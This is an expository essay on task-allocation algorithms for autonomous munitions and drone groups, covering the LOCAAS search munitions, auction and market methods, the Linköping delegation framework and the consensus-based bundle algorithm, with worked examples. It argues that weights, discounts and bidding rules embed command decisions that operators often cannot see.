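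They had even less basis for testing the 90% identification threshold. In their simulation, a munition's confidence depends on the angle from which it views an object, and a second look from another angle can raise it. But the simulation does not model misidentification, so munitions never attack the wrong object, and lowering the threshold to 70% would have saved time with no apparent harm. If the confidence figures were accurate in real use, an attack made at exactly 90% confidence would have a one in ten chance of being a mistake. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what else is in the area, and a commander would expect a say in the decision.

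Schumacher and colleagues call the choice of weights "one of the critical questions" and say that different values suit different situations. They describe their formulas as a simplified scheme, meant to give top priority to killing a target of the most valuable type. The researchers set the weights, and the paper describes no operator who could see or change them after release.

### Later versions of the allocator

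Chandler, Swaroop and colleagues (2004), in *Complexity in UAV Cooperative Control*, describe how the laboratory's allocator developed. When it planned only one task ahead, it used six of eight munitions to deal with three targets. The next version first divided the group into a search team and an attack team of at most four munitions, the fewest that could attack three targets and verify the results. One munition made all three damage checks. The limit of four keeps munitions available for the search and also determines how much of the force can attack at once.

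Schumacher, Chandler and Pachter (2003), in *UAV Task Assignment with Timing Constraints*, replaced the value scores with the aim of minimising the total flying time needed to classify, attack and verify every known target. The group can no longer pass over a minor target to keep searching, and it needs at least one more munition than there are targets, or the problem has no solution. Fuel only limits how far a munition can fly, so the sacrifice rule disappears and flight times largely determine which munitions the group expends. The calculation was too slow to run on board except in extremely simple cases, and it was proposed mainly as a benchmark for faster methods.

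### Cooperation and false targets

Munitions that can mistake a harmless vehicle for a target have a problem that the 2002 simulation left out. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, measures it with the false target attack rate, α. This is the number of lookalike objects per square kilometre multiplied by the chance that a munition attacks one when it meets it. If a munition searches an area A for a single target at a random location, its chance of reaching that target is

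(1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

because a munition that attacks a lookalike on the way never arrives. For an area of 50 square kilometres, the chance is 79% when α is 0.01 and only 20% when α is 0.1. Jacques says that previous analyses found this rate to be the single most critical factor in the success of such munitions. He also notes that a simulation with several kinds of non-target can estimate the expected damage to civilian vehicles.

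It might seem that munitions could make up for such errors by working together. Gillen tested a simple form of cooperation, in which a munition could leave its search to join an attack on a target that another had found. It did so when this sum reached 1:

w₁ × share of search time used + w₂ × target priority + w₃ × range rate − w₄ × (munitions already engaged − 1)

The range rate term is highest when the munition is flying directly away from the target, since it is then unlikely to pass over the target anyway. Gillen simulated eight munitions and eight real targets in about 300 square kilometres and looked for the weights that gave the best results.

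With weak warheads and clustered targets, the best weights were 0.77, 0.14, 0.35 and 0. A munition flying directly away from a high-priority target would turn back for it after about 13 of its 20 minutes, and for a low-priority target after about 15. When the targets were widely scattered, the best weights were 0.71, 0.48, 0.1 and 0.1, and the times became about 12 and 19 minutes. The gap between the two times grew from two minutes to seven, although the targets' priorities were the same.

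Cooperation improved the average of Gillen's four measures by 5 to 7%, but most of this came from extra hits. The number of different targets destroyed rose by at most 4% and fell slightly in one scenario. When Gillen took the best weights from one scenario and used them in another, the improvement usually shrank to between zero and 2%, and sometimes the munitions did worse than without cooperation. A staff would need to know the layout of the targets to choose good weights, but the munitions were sent to discover that layout. Cooperation also failed to compensate for a high rate of false target attacks, because a munition that misidentified an object passed its mistake on to the others.

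Dunkel changed the laboratory's simulation so that munitions could misidentify objects and attacks could fail. Dunkel also added two weights, one for the value of searching relative to attacking and one for the value of low-priority targets, and first tuned them to raise both the number of kills and a score taken from Gillen. The score gave two points for a hit on a high-priority target, one for a low-priority target and minus one for a non-target, so hitting a civilian vehicle cancelled out one hit on a low-priority target.

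With a kill probability of 0.5 and no false targets, letting munitions join each other's attacks raised the average score from 6.28 to 12.29, but the average number of targets killed fell from 1.29 to 1.09. Several munitions were hitting the same few targets, and every hit earned points even if the target was already dead. In every scenario, the best weight for searching was zero.

Dunkel called this choice of measures poor and repeated some of the experiments with the weights tuned to increase kills and reduce attacks on false targets. The table gives the averages for eight munitions with a kill probability of 0.5.

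| False target attack rate (per km²) | No cooperation | Joint attacks | Joint classification and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 kills, 0 false attacks | 1.93 kills, 0 false attacks | 1.89 kills, 0 false attacks |
| 0.005 | 1.79 kills, 1.28 false attacks | 1.49 kills, 0.88 false attacks | 1.76 kills, 0.15 false attacks |
| 0.01 | 1.65 kills, 2.35 false attacks | 1.32 kills, 1.65 false attacks | 1.85 kills, 0.14 false attacks |
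| 0.02 | 1.39 kills, 3.72 false attacks | 0 kills, 0 false attacks | 1.78 kills, 0.41 false attacks |

Joint attacks alone produced fewer kills than no cooperation. At the highest rate, the tuning produced weights under which no munition attacked anything. Calling off an attack is a command decision, and here it followed from how the tuning traded kills against false attacks.

Requiring more than one look before an attack worked much better. The extra looks took some search time, which meant fewer kills when there were no false targets, but at the highest false target rate they cut false attacks from 3.72 to 0.41 and increased kills. This is fairly good evidence for a strict identification rule in cluttered terrain, but it comes from a simulation with stationary targets and perfect communications, and Dunkel tuned the weights separately for each method and each false target rate. Gozaydin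 (2003), in *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found a less favourable trade, in which cooperation significantly reduced both attacks on false targets and the number of targets killed.

### What became of LOCAAS

In December 1998 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract to demonstrate a powered LOCAAS, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (Parsch, 2006) describes a 45 kg weapon that could loiter for about 30 minutes and attack a target matching a stored signature. In a full test in March 2003, the weapon searched for and destroyed a target on its own for the first time. Lockheed Martin then added a two-way satellite link, because an attack in which no operator could intervene was undesirable in many tactical situations.

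*Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (Aerospace News, 2005) reported that the weapon was redirected in flight during a test on 21 October 2005, with an operator taking part over the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the total at five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead. The October test involved a single munition, so there was no group to divide tasks among.

Parsch wrote in September 2006 that the Air Force had still not decided whether to buy LOCAAS, and Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest explanation. It says defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission,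 and that a data link could have solved the problem but would have added costs and new vulnerabilities. The laboratory's sacrifice rule would have conflicted with that concern, since it keeps munitions searching while they have plenty of fuel and makes them most ready to attack at the end of the flight.

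## Auctions and markets: how the bidding rule sets the team's aim

The Air Force laboratory's search munitions shared all their data, and each one solved the whole allocation. In an auction, a drone instead calculates its own bid for a task and sends the others little more than that number, so they don't need to know its route or how much fuel it has. The bidding rule, which produces the number, largely determines what the group's allocation is good at.

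### The Contract Net: announce, bid, award

Robot auctions descend from a method that Smith designed for networks of computers in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). The computer with a task to give out is the manager, and the computer that takes it on is the contractor. Any computer can be either one, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith's main example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. One round goes as follows:

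1. Node 25 needs sensor data, so it announces the task. The message gives the type of task, the manager's position, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in area A), the information that a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from the manager. Just before the deadline, it bids for the nearest manager's task. Node 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
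3. Node 25 chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from two of the three.

The bids in this example are descriptions. Contractors want a manager close by, while managers want good coverage, so the two sides judge the bids differently. Smith warned that a single priority number is generally not enough to rank tasks, because using one assumes that all nodes agree on what is important and that importance can be measured on one scale. Most later robot auctions rely on both assumptions.

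Some of the protocol's details would be command decisions in a group of armed drones. Smith's program handled contracts in the order they arrived, so an urgent task could wait behind a trivial one, and Smith was still looking for criteria for interrupting work. A manager may also loosen the conditions for bidding if every node replies that it is ineligible. That is harmless when the condition is a type of sensor, but if the condition were that only a drone with a working video link may attack, the software would be relaxing an order.

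### Bertsekas's auction: bidding with prices

In 1979 Dimitri Bertsekas proposed an auction that solves the one-to-one assignment problem with prices. Every target starts with a price of zero. A drone without a target bids on the target whose value to it, minus the price, is highest. It raises that target's price by the gap in value minus price between its best and second-best options, plus a small fixed increment, and displaces any drone that held the target. The displaced drone then bids again. The auction ends when every drone has a target.

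In the first example, with the launcher's value at 8, drone A's expected scores for the radar, launcher and truck are 9, 7.2 and 3.6, B's are 6, 4 and 2.4, and C's are 4, 2.4 and 3.2. If the increment is 0.1 and A bids first, the auction takes four bids.

| Bidder | Best target after price | Second-best target after price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Radar, 9.0 | Launcher, 7.2 | Radar, 1.9 |
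| B | Radar, 4.1 | Launcher, 4.0 | Radar, 2.1 |
| A | Launcher, 7.2 | Radar, 6.9 | Launcher, 0.4 |
| C | Truck, 3.2 | Launcher, 2.0 | Truck, 1.3 |

Drone A goes to the launcher, B to the radar and C to the truck, which gives the best possible total of 16.4. B outbid A for the radar because A had a good alternative and B did not.

The auction's total falls short of the best possible total by at most the increment multiplied by the number of drones. A larger increment usually means fewer bids, so an engineer might raise it to save time, but this seemingly technical change can cancel a change of priority. With an increment of 0.5, A's first bid would push the radar's price to 2.3, and B would then prefer the launcher. A would keep the radar, and the total would be 16.2. That total is well within the guarantee, but someone had raised the launcher's value from 5 to 8 to change this very allocation.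 With the larger increment and A bidding first, the launcher's value would have to pass 8.75, rather than 7.5, before A went there.

### Robot markets and the resale of tasks

*A Free Market Architecture for Coordinating Multiple Robots* (Stentz and Dias, 1999) proposed running a robot team as a small economy, in which each robot earns virtual money for completing tasks and pays for the resources it uses. *A Free Market Architecture for Distributed Control of a Multirobot System* (Dias and Stentz, 2000) simulated several robots that divided up the sensing of a building's interior by bidding and negotiating for profit.

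*Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, a survey by Kalra, Zlot and colleagues (2005) from the same research group, illustrates one auction round with rovers on Mars. Each site carries a maximum reward of $50, and travel costs $2 per metre. Robot A is 5 metres from a site and bids $10. Robot B is 10 metres away and bids $20, so A wins. No robot will take a site that adds more than 25 metres to its path, because the trip would cost more than the reward. The reward and the travel cost determine which sites the team leaves unvisited, much as target values and weapon costs do in weapon-target assignment.

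The winner can also auction the task to a teammate. Suppose A discovers that a ravine is in the way and the real route costs $40, while B has moved to within 6 metres of the site. A auctions the site, B bids $12, and A pays B to go. This saves A $28 and lowers the team's total cost by the same amount. In the TraderBots system, a robot that finds a better way to divide work among several teammates can buy their tasks, subcontract them to others and keep the saving as profit.

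Robots that resell tasks can get stuck at an allocation that no single sale improves. Kalra and colleagues report a proof that robots will eventually reach the best allocation if they can also swap tasks and make deals among several parties, though this may take a great many trades. Another study found better allocations when some robots accepted trades that left them worse off. Other researchers have extended the idea to markets in which drones trade shares of an allowed risk.

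When drones can resell tasks to each other, the allocation a commander approves at launch is only a starting point. If it matters that a particular drone does a task, perhaps because its operator knows the area, someone has to forbid the resale of that task or give the operator's knowledge a value in the bidding.

### Two bidding rules on the same line

Designers of a robot market can choose the bidding rule to suit the team's aim. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) analyses how well various bidding rules serve different team objectives. Its companion paper, *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination* (Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2005), proposes a way to derive the rule from the objective. Each robot bids the amount by which the team's score on that objective would worsen if the robot won the task.

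If the aim is to minimise the team's total travel, a robot bids the extra distance the task adds to its route. If the aim is to reach the last location as early as possible, it bids the length of its whole route with the task included. A robot can calculate either bid without knowing what the others are doing.

Suppose two drones are at kilometres 0 and 10 on a straight line and have to search sectors at kilometres 2, 4 and 6. They fly one kilometre a minute. In each round of the auction, the drone with the lowest bid on any open sector wins that sector.

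If each drone bids the extra distance it would have to fly, the first drone wins the sector at 2 with a bid of 2. Flying on to 4 would add another 2 kilometres, so it wins that sector as well. In the last round, it bids 2 for the sector at 6 and the second drone bids 4, so the first drone gets all three sectors.

With bids for the whole route, the first drone again wins the sector at 2. It then bids 4 for the sector at 4, which ties with the second drone's bid of 4 for the sector at 6. The auction can award either sector first without changing who wins the other in the next round, because the first drone would bid 6 for the sector at 6 and the second drone would bid 6 for the sector at 4.

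| | Bid the extra distance | Bid the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| First drone searches | 2, 4 and 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Second drone searches | Nothing | 6 |
| Total travel | 6 km | 8 km |
| Last sector reached after | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

The first rule concentrates the exposure on one drone and keeps the other in reserve, while the second splits the exposure between them and leaves no reserve. If every kilometre carried a 2% chance of being shot down, the first rule would give one drone an 11% risk of loss and the other no risk. The second rule would give each drone a risk of about 8%, with a 15% chance of losing at least one. But it would also get a drone to the farthest sector two minutes sooner and raise the chance of reaching that sector at the first attempt from 89% to 92%. Commanders weigh these same risks and benefits against each other, and here the choice is in the one line of code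 that defines what a bid measures.

The reserve also depends on where the drones and sectors happen to be. If the second drone had started at kilometre 7, it would have won the sector at kilometre 6 in the first round with a bid of 1.

### How the auction format matters

The aim can change even when the bids still measure distance. In a parallel auction, the drones bid for all the sectors at once, each as if it were the only one. The first drone would bid 2, 4 and 6 kilometres, and the second 8, 6 and 4. The second drone would win the third sector with its bid of 4, and total travel would be 8 kilometres. A team that switched to this format for speed would lose its reserve without anyone changing the objective.

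*The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) shows how inefficient a parallel auction can be. If several robots start close together and all the targets are clustered far away, the auction may send every robot on the long trip when one could visit all the targets. With n robots, the team then travels almost n times as far as necessary. A sequential auction, which awards one target at a time and lets the robots bid again after each award, keeps the total distance to at most twice the shortest possible on known terrain. A combinatorial auction, in which robots bid on every possible set of targets, finds the best allocation, but the number of sets doubles with each extra target.

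The factor-of-two guarantee applies only to total travel. Kalra and colleagues report from the 2005 analysis that when the aim is to finish early and robots bid their whole routes, the worst-case guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of robots. An engineer who prefers methods with strong guarantees therefore has a reason to choose total travel as the aim, regardless of whether the mission needs a reserve or a quick result.

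Tovey and colleagues derived bidding rules for three aims: the least total travel, the earliest finish and the lowest average time to reach a target. In their experiments, each rule produced better results for its own aim than the other two rules did.

Recent comparisons also find that the best method depends on the aim. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares auction-based and other decentralized methods on total travel and on the longest distance any one robot travels. HIPC, in which each robot predicts the whole team's allocation, was one of the two best on total travel. DMCHBA's longest route was shorter than HIPC's, while PI's was the longest of all the methods under every communication condition tested, although PI sent few messages. A staff that chose HIPC for its low total travel would probably be accepting a longer flight for the drone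 that travels farthest.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a widely used auction without an auctioneer, on total travel, which its usual scoring was not designed to minimise. Its median result was 81 to 84% of optimal, so the robots travelled roughly a fifth farther than necessary. Their own method, in which robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks, reached about 97%. They did not measure how long the robots would take to reach every location, so the result doesn't show which method would finish the mission first.

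### A common currency for fuel, time, ammunition and loss

Distance is a convenient bid because every drone measures it in the same unit. A military task also uses time, fuel and perhaps a missile, and the drone may not survive. An auction that compares single numbers needs to convert all of these into one unit.

Suppose drone P can search a sector in 6 minutes with a 3% chance of being shot down, and drone Q needs 10 minutes but has only a 1% chance. If losing a drone counts as much as 100 minutes of flying, P bids 6 + 3 = 9 and Q bids 10 + 1 = 11, so P gets the task with the lower bid. If a loss counts as 300 minutes, P bids 15 and Q bids 13, so Q gets it. The choice changes at 200 minutes, so someone has to decide whether a drone is worth more or less than that. The answer will be different for a cheap quadcopter and for the last aircraft with a working radar.

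The bidding rule also needs a rate for ammunition. If a missile counts as 5 minutes of flight, a drone will fly up to 5 minutes longer to do a job without firing one. That may suit a force with full magazines, but a commander might want the rate to be 50 minutes on the last day before resupply.

The system's designer sets these rates, as the literature openly acknowledges. An earlier survey, *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), defines the global objective function as a statement of "the system designer's preferences" and counts the lack of a formal way to design cost and revenue functions among the biggest drawbacks of robot markets. Koenig and colleagues point out that robots, unlike human bidders, have no reason to bid strategically, because the designer controls both the auction and the robots' preferences. The robots therefore bid honestly, but every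 bid reflects the designer's judgement.

The rates are also hard to see, because nobody can tell from a bid of 9 that 6 points are for time and 3 for risk. Drones could report the parts separately, as Smith's nodes reported their sensors, but their messages would be longer. During a mission, a new rate has to reach the whole group, as a new target value does in Distributed Marginal Return. If Q received the new figure of 300 minutes and P still used 100, Q would bid 13 and P would bid 9, so P would go, although the change was meant to keep it back.

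Recent methods put more factors into the bid or make the bidding rule harder to interpret. *Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring* (Feng, 2026) combines flight distance, task efficiency, completion time and time windows in one allocation problem, and reports a resource utilisation rate of 99.8%. If that figure measures the share of drones at work, it is excellent for monitoring, but a commander who wanted a reserve would see it as a fault. *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written bidding formula with a learned one, because the greedy formulas often lead to poor allocations. An engineer could tell an officer the rate at which a hand-written formula trades one factor against another, but a learned scheme may contain no single number for that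 rate.

### The Linköping reply: allocation as delegation

One objection to auctions is that they hide authority. A drone attacks or searches because it made the lowest bid, and nobody seems to have ordered it to. A simple remedy is to have a person approve the result. The review *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025) describes a method in which a human supervisor must accept the allocation after the auction. The supervisor can then stop a bad assignment but still doesn't see the rule that produced it.

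Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden went further and made the allocation itself a chain of delegation that starts with a person. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, write each step as

Delegate(A, B, task, constraints)

where A hands the task to B, and either can be a human operator or a drone. A must have the goal and believe that B can achieve it, and B must believe so too. If the delegation succeeds, B is committed to the task, and both parties know it. B can delegate parts of the task to others, and the constraints that came with the task pass down with them. A task that comes with only a goal and few constraints leaves the drone a lot of freedom, while a fixed sequence of actions with many constraints leaves it little. The operator sets the limit, which the drone may not exceed.

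The task takes the form of a tree. In one example, the top node represents scanning two areas and then flying to a destination. The node below it represents scanning areas A and B at the same time. Each node has a start time, an end time and a field for the name of the assigned drone, and constraints link these across the tree.

An auction still takes place, but it has a smaller role. Landén, Heintz and Doherty, in *Complex Task Allocation in Mixed-Initiative Delegation*, describe the procedure for each node:

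1. The drone in charge finds all the drones with the capabilities for the task.
2. They bid their marginal cost, such as the extra time the task would take them, and the drone in charge ranks them from lowest to highest.
3. It tries the lowest bidder first and checks whether that choice is consistent with every constraint so far. If not, it tries the next one.
4. If no candidate fits, it goes back and changes an earlier assignment.

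The bids therefore determine only the order in which the software tries the drones, and it rejects any drone that would violate a constraint, however low its bid. In the example with the three sectors, suppose the operator requires the group to reach all of them within five minutes. The first drone wins the sectors at 2 and 4 and makes the lowest bid for the one at 6. But it would take six minutes to get there, so the software gives that sector to the second drone. The operator gets the faster search by setting a deadline, without having to know anything about bidding rules.

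This answers the objection about authority well, because every assignment traces back through named delegations to whoever started the mission. Afterward, the tree also records what each drone did, including errors and repairs. The researchers built a prototype for unmanned aircraft and worked through a case in which the aircraft deliver food and medical supplies to injured people, so they have not applied the framework to missions involving weapons or an enemy.

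It answers the criticism about exchange rates less well. When several allocations satisfy the constraints, the software takes the first one it finds, and the bids influence which one that is. If an operator forgot to ask for a reserve, whether they get one would depend on how the drones calculate their marginal cost. Constraints are also absolute, so a deadline of five minutes rules out a much safer plan that takes five minutes and ten seconds.

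That rigidity is useful when orders conflict. Suppose the operator wants all three sectors reached within five minutes but also wants a single drone to search them, so that the other stays in reserve, and no allocation can do both. An objective function with a weight for each aim would resolve the conflict without the operator and return a plan. The Linköping algorithm tests every possible allocation before it reports failure, so a failure means that the orders cannot all be met, and the operator has to decide whether to drop the deadline or the reserve.

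## The consensus-based bundle algorithm: allocation without a central auctioneer

In the Linköping system, one drone collects the bids for a task and ranks the bidders, much as the manager does in the Contract Net. If the others lose contact with that drone, the auction stops. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) showed how to hold an auction without an auctioneer in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Every drone keeps its own record of the highest bid on each task and who made it. Neighbouring drones exchange and correct these records until the whole group has the same list of winners, a process known as consensus.

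The method came from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on search and tracking missions. *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (Brunet, 2008) presented three versions. The first is an auction that gives each drone a single task, and the second repeats that auction to build up a schedule. In the third, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), drones bid on several tasks at once. CBBA found much better allocations than the repeated auctions and settled faster. In a simulator that Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft company, had developed with MIT, it also responded faster and tracked targets better than the algorithm then in use.

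Researchers still compare new methods against CBBA. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of decentralized allocation and lists recent versions that handle limited payloads or split a large swarm into clusters.

### The single-task version

Each drone starts with a list that shows a highest bid of zero for every target. The auction then runs in rounds of two phases:

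1. A drone without a target calculates what each target is worth to it and ignores those where it cannot beat the bid on its list. It picks the best of the rest and enters its own bid.
2. The drones send their lists to their neighbours, and each drone replaces its entries with any higher ones it receives. A drone that finds a higher bid on its own target gives the target up and bids again in the next round.

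In the earlier example with drones A, B and C, the radar is worth 10, the launcher 8 and the truck 4. All three drones bid for the radar, and A wins with 9 against B's 6 and C's 4. In the next round, B takes the launcher with a bid of 4 and C takes the truck with 3.2. The winning bids total 16.2, slightly below the best possible 16.4.

A stays on the radar despite the launcher's higher value, as it did with the larger increment in Bertsekas's auction. Each drone chooses its own highest-scoring target without considering how that choice affects the others, so A moves only when the launcher's value passes 10, rather than 7.5. A staff officer who tested the new value on a planning computer with an exact method would see A fly to the launcher, but in the air A would stay on the radar.

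### Building a bundle

In CBBA, each drone keeps five lists:

- the bundle, which holds its tasks in the order it added them
- the path, which holds the same tasks in the order it will carry them out
- the highest bid it knows for each task
- the drone that made each of those bids
- time stamps showing how recent its information about each other drone is

It sends the last three to its neighbours and keeps its bundle and path to itself.

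A drone's bid on a task is its marginal gain. If S is the score of a path, drone i's bid on task j is

cᵢⱼ = maxₙ S(path with j inserted at position n) − S(path)

The drone tries each task at every position in its path, keeps the best position, and bids the amount the task would improve the path. It adds the task with its highest bid among those where it can outbid the recorded winner. It then recalculates its other bids with that task in its path, and repeats this until it can win no more tasks or reaches its task limit.

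Suppose two drones are at kilometres 0 and 10 on a line and fly one kilometre a minute. Targets at kilometres 2 and 4 are worth 10 each, and a target at kilometre 9 is worth 6. A target's value is multiplied by 0.9 for every minute before a drone reaches it, and each drone can take up to three targets. The drones make the following bids.

| | Target at 2 | Target at 4 | Target at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
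| First drone | 8.1 | 6.56 | 2.32 |
| Second drone | 4.30 | 5.31 | 5.4 |

The first drone begins with the target at 2, which it values at 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The target at 4 then adds 6.56 and the target at 9 adds 2.32, so its bundle is 2, 4, 9. The second drone works from the other end, so its bundle is 9, 4, 2. The drones have not yet communicated, so both plan to attack all three targets.

The drones then exchange lists. The second drone's bid of 5.4 for the target at 9 beats the first drone's, so the first drone drops that target. The second drone drops the targets at 4 and 2. Neither can outbid the other in the next round, so the first drone keeps two targets and the second keeps one. The total score is 8.1 + 6.56 + 5.4 = 20.06, the best possible in this case.

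### How the drones settle conflicting lists

When a list arrives, the drone goes through it task by task and applies one of three rules, which Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, summarise:

- **Update:** It copies the sender's bid and winner if the sender knows of a better bid or has newer information. If the drone had the task itself, it drops it.
- **Reset:** It clears the entry if the two records don't show who has the task, for example because each drone lists the other as the winner.
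- **Leave:** It keeps its own entry if its information is at least as good as the sender's.

The time stamps prevent old bids from blocking a task. Suppose drone C bids 9 for a target and later gives up the target, but drone D hasn't heard and keeps relaying the bid. If the highest bid always won, no drone with a lower bid could take the target. The other drones can tell from the time stamps that their information about C is more recent than D's, so they ignore the old bid.

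A drone that loses a task also releases every task it added after that one, because it calculated the later bids on the assumption that it would do the earlier task. Suppose a drone has one target worth 10 two kilometres to the west and another worth 10 three kilometres to the east. It bids 8.1 for the western target. It would then reach the eastern target after seven minutes, so it bids 4.78 for that one. If another drone wins the western target, the first drone could fly straight east, arrive in three minutes and bid 7.29. If it kept its old bid, it could lose the eastern target to a drone that bid 6.

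One lost bid can therefore reopen most of a drone's schedule. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* tests an asynchronous version in which drones don't wait for a common round, and the same rule applies there.

In the standard version, every drone broadcasts in every round, even if it has nothing new to report. In the version by Sao and colleagues, a drone broadcasts only when a bid or a winner on its lists has changed. This reduced the number of messages by up to 52% in their simulations, and they prove that the final allocation is the same as in the standard version.

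### What the two guarantees cover

The first guarantee is that the drones will agree within at most N × D rounds, where N is the number of assignments to make and D is the network diameter, the largest number of radio hops between any two drones. N is the smaller of the number of tasks and the number of drones times the bundle limit. For 20 drones with 40 tasks and enough capacity for them all, the maximum is 40 rounds if every drone can communicate directly with every other, and 760 if they form a chain in which each communicates only with its neighbours.

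The proof starts with the highest bid in the group. If bids never rise as drones add tasks, no later bid can beat it. After D rounds every drone has heard of it, so that assignment is final. The same argument then applies to the highest bid on the remaining tasks, and so on. The proof requires a connected network that doesn't change, drones that exchange their lists in step, and a score with diminishing gains.

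The drones usually agree much sooner than the limit, because most conflicts are between drones close together in the network, which can settle them directly. In tests with 5 to 20 robots, Rodriguez and colleagues found that even the slower runs of CBBA took about six to nine rounds.

A drone also needs to know when the others have finished. In *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues have the group stop once the number of rounds without a changed bid exceeds twice the network diameter. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations*, Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of rule took too long for their satellites. Theirs stop after one round without changes or at a fixed limit, which generally left few or no conflicts. A remaining conflict between cameras wastes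 a picture, but between armed drones it could send two weapons to one target and none to another.

The second guarantee is that the total score will be at least half of the best possible. This guarantee requires diminishing gains and accurate information. The following scores come close to the worst case for two drones that can take one target each.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 9.9 |
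| Drone B | 9.9 | 0 |

A outbids B for target 1 by 0.1. B can do nothing useful against target 2, perhaps because it has the wrong warhead, so the group scores 10. If A had taken target 2 and left target 1 to B, the group would have scored 19.8. The group's score is therefore 50.5% of the best possible, and a smaller gap between the bids would bring that figure closer to 50%.

The guarantee applies to half of the score as someone defined it, which may have little to do with military success. In this case the group leaves target 2 alone. If target 2 is the radar covering the route to target 1, the whole strike could fail even though the allocation meets its guarantee. The guarantee also applies only when the group is trying to maximise a score. Rodriguez and colleagues note in their paper on grouped bidding that it is considerably weaker when the aim is to minimise total travel.

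### How the time discount sets priorities

The factor of 0.9 in the example is a time discount. It determines how the group weighs importance against speed, even though it looks like a technical setting.

Suppose a lone drone with one weapon can reach a target worth 4 in 2 minutes or a target worth 10 in 12 minutes.

| Discount per minute | Near target, worth 4 | Far target, worth 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
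| 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.82 | Near |
| 0.95 | 3.61 | 5.40 | Far |

The choice changes at about 0.912. At 0.9 a target loses half its value in 6.6 minutes, and at 0.95 in 13.5 minutes. A commander could say which time suits the mission, but would probably find it hard to choose between 0.9 and 0.95 without this conversion.

The discount can also decide which targets a group attacks. If each of the two drones in the earlier example carried only one weapon, the first would take the target at position 2. The second would assign a discounted value of 5.4 to the target at position 9 and 5.31 to the target at position 4, so it would attack the one at 9, worth 6, and leave the one at 4, worth 10, untouched. A discount of 0.91 would reverse that choice.

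The factor may reflect an estimate that intelligence staff should make, such as a 10% chance each minute that a target moves away, or the commander's priority on early results, or both. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, while a bridge will still be there the next day, so using the same factor for both targets makes the drones rush to the bridge for no reason. A designer could give each target its own factor.

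Often nobody in command has chosen the factor. The documentation of space-simulator, an open-source simulator that includes CBBA, lists a default of 0.999. At that setting, a target's value halves in about 11.5 minutes if the factor applies per second, or about 11.5 hours if it applies per minute. The lone drone would fly to the far target in either case. A user who never opened the configuration file would not know that anyone had chosen a factor.

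The discount isn't visible in the bids, and neither is an exchange rate between time and risk. A bid of 5.4 could come from a target worth 6 that is one minute away or from a target worth 10 that is nearly six minutes away.

A new discount also has to reach every drone. Suppose an operator raises the discount from 0.9 to 0.95 for the two drones in the first example. If both receive it, the allocation stays the same. If only the second drone receives it, that drone bids 7.35 for the target at 4 and beats the first drone's 6.56. It then attacks the target after six minutes instead of four, a delay the operator did not intend.

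### Diminishing gains and massed effect

Both guarantees depend on diminishing marginal gain, meaning that adding tasks to a drone's bundle can never raise its bid on another task. Scores with a time discount meet this condition, since an extra stop can only delay a drone's arrival elsewhere. According to Sao and colleagues, the condition also encourages the group to spread its tasks instead of giving many to one drone. Their version of the problem requires the group to make as many assignments as its bundle limits allow, so a drone with room in its bundle cannot stay in reserve while a target remains unassigned.

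Commanders often want gains that increase rather than diminish. Suppose an air defence site has two radars and works as long as one survives. Destroying the first might be worth 2 and destroying the second 8, because losing both shuts down the site. A ship whose defences can stop four drones is a more extreme case. Only the fifth attacker adds any value, so a commander would send at least five drones or none. If each drone in an auction bids its own marginal gain, no drone will bid first on the ship, because a single attacker achieves nothing.

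The standard algorithm could not represent such an attack anyway. It assigns each task to at most one drone, and the group's score is the sum of the scores for each drone's path, so no term can reward two drones for acting together. The 2025 survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension, the consensus-based grouping algorithm, for tasks that need more than one drone. A user who wants massed attacks therefore has to choose different software before the mission and cannot get them by raising a target's value.

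An ordinary penalty for fuel use can also violate the condition. Suppose two targets worth 10 points each are at kilometres 10 and 11, with one drone at kilometre 0 and another at kilometre 21. Each kilometre of flight subtracts half a point from a bid. The first drone bids 5 for the target at kilometre 10. Once it plans to go there, the other target is only a kilometre further, so it bids 9.5 for that. The second drone likewise bids 5 for the target at kilometre 11 and then 9.5 for the target at kilometre 10.

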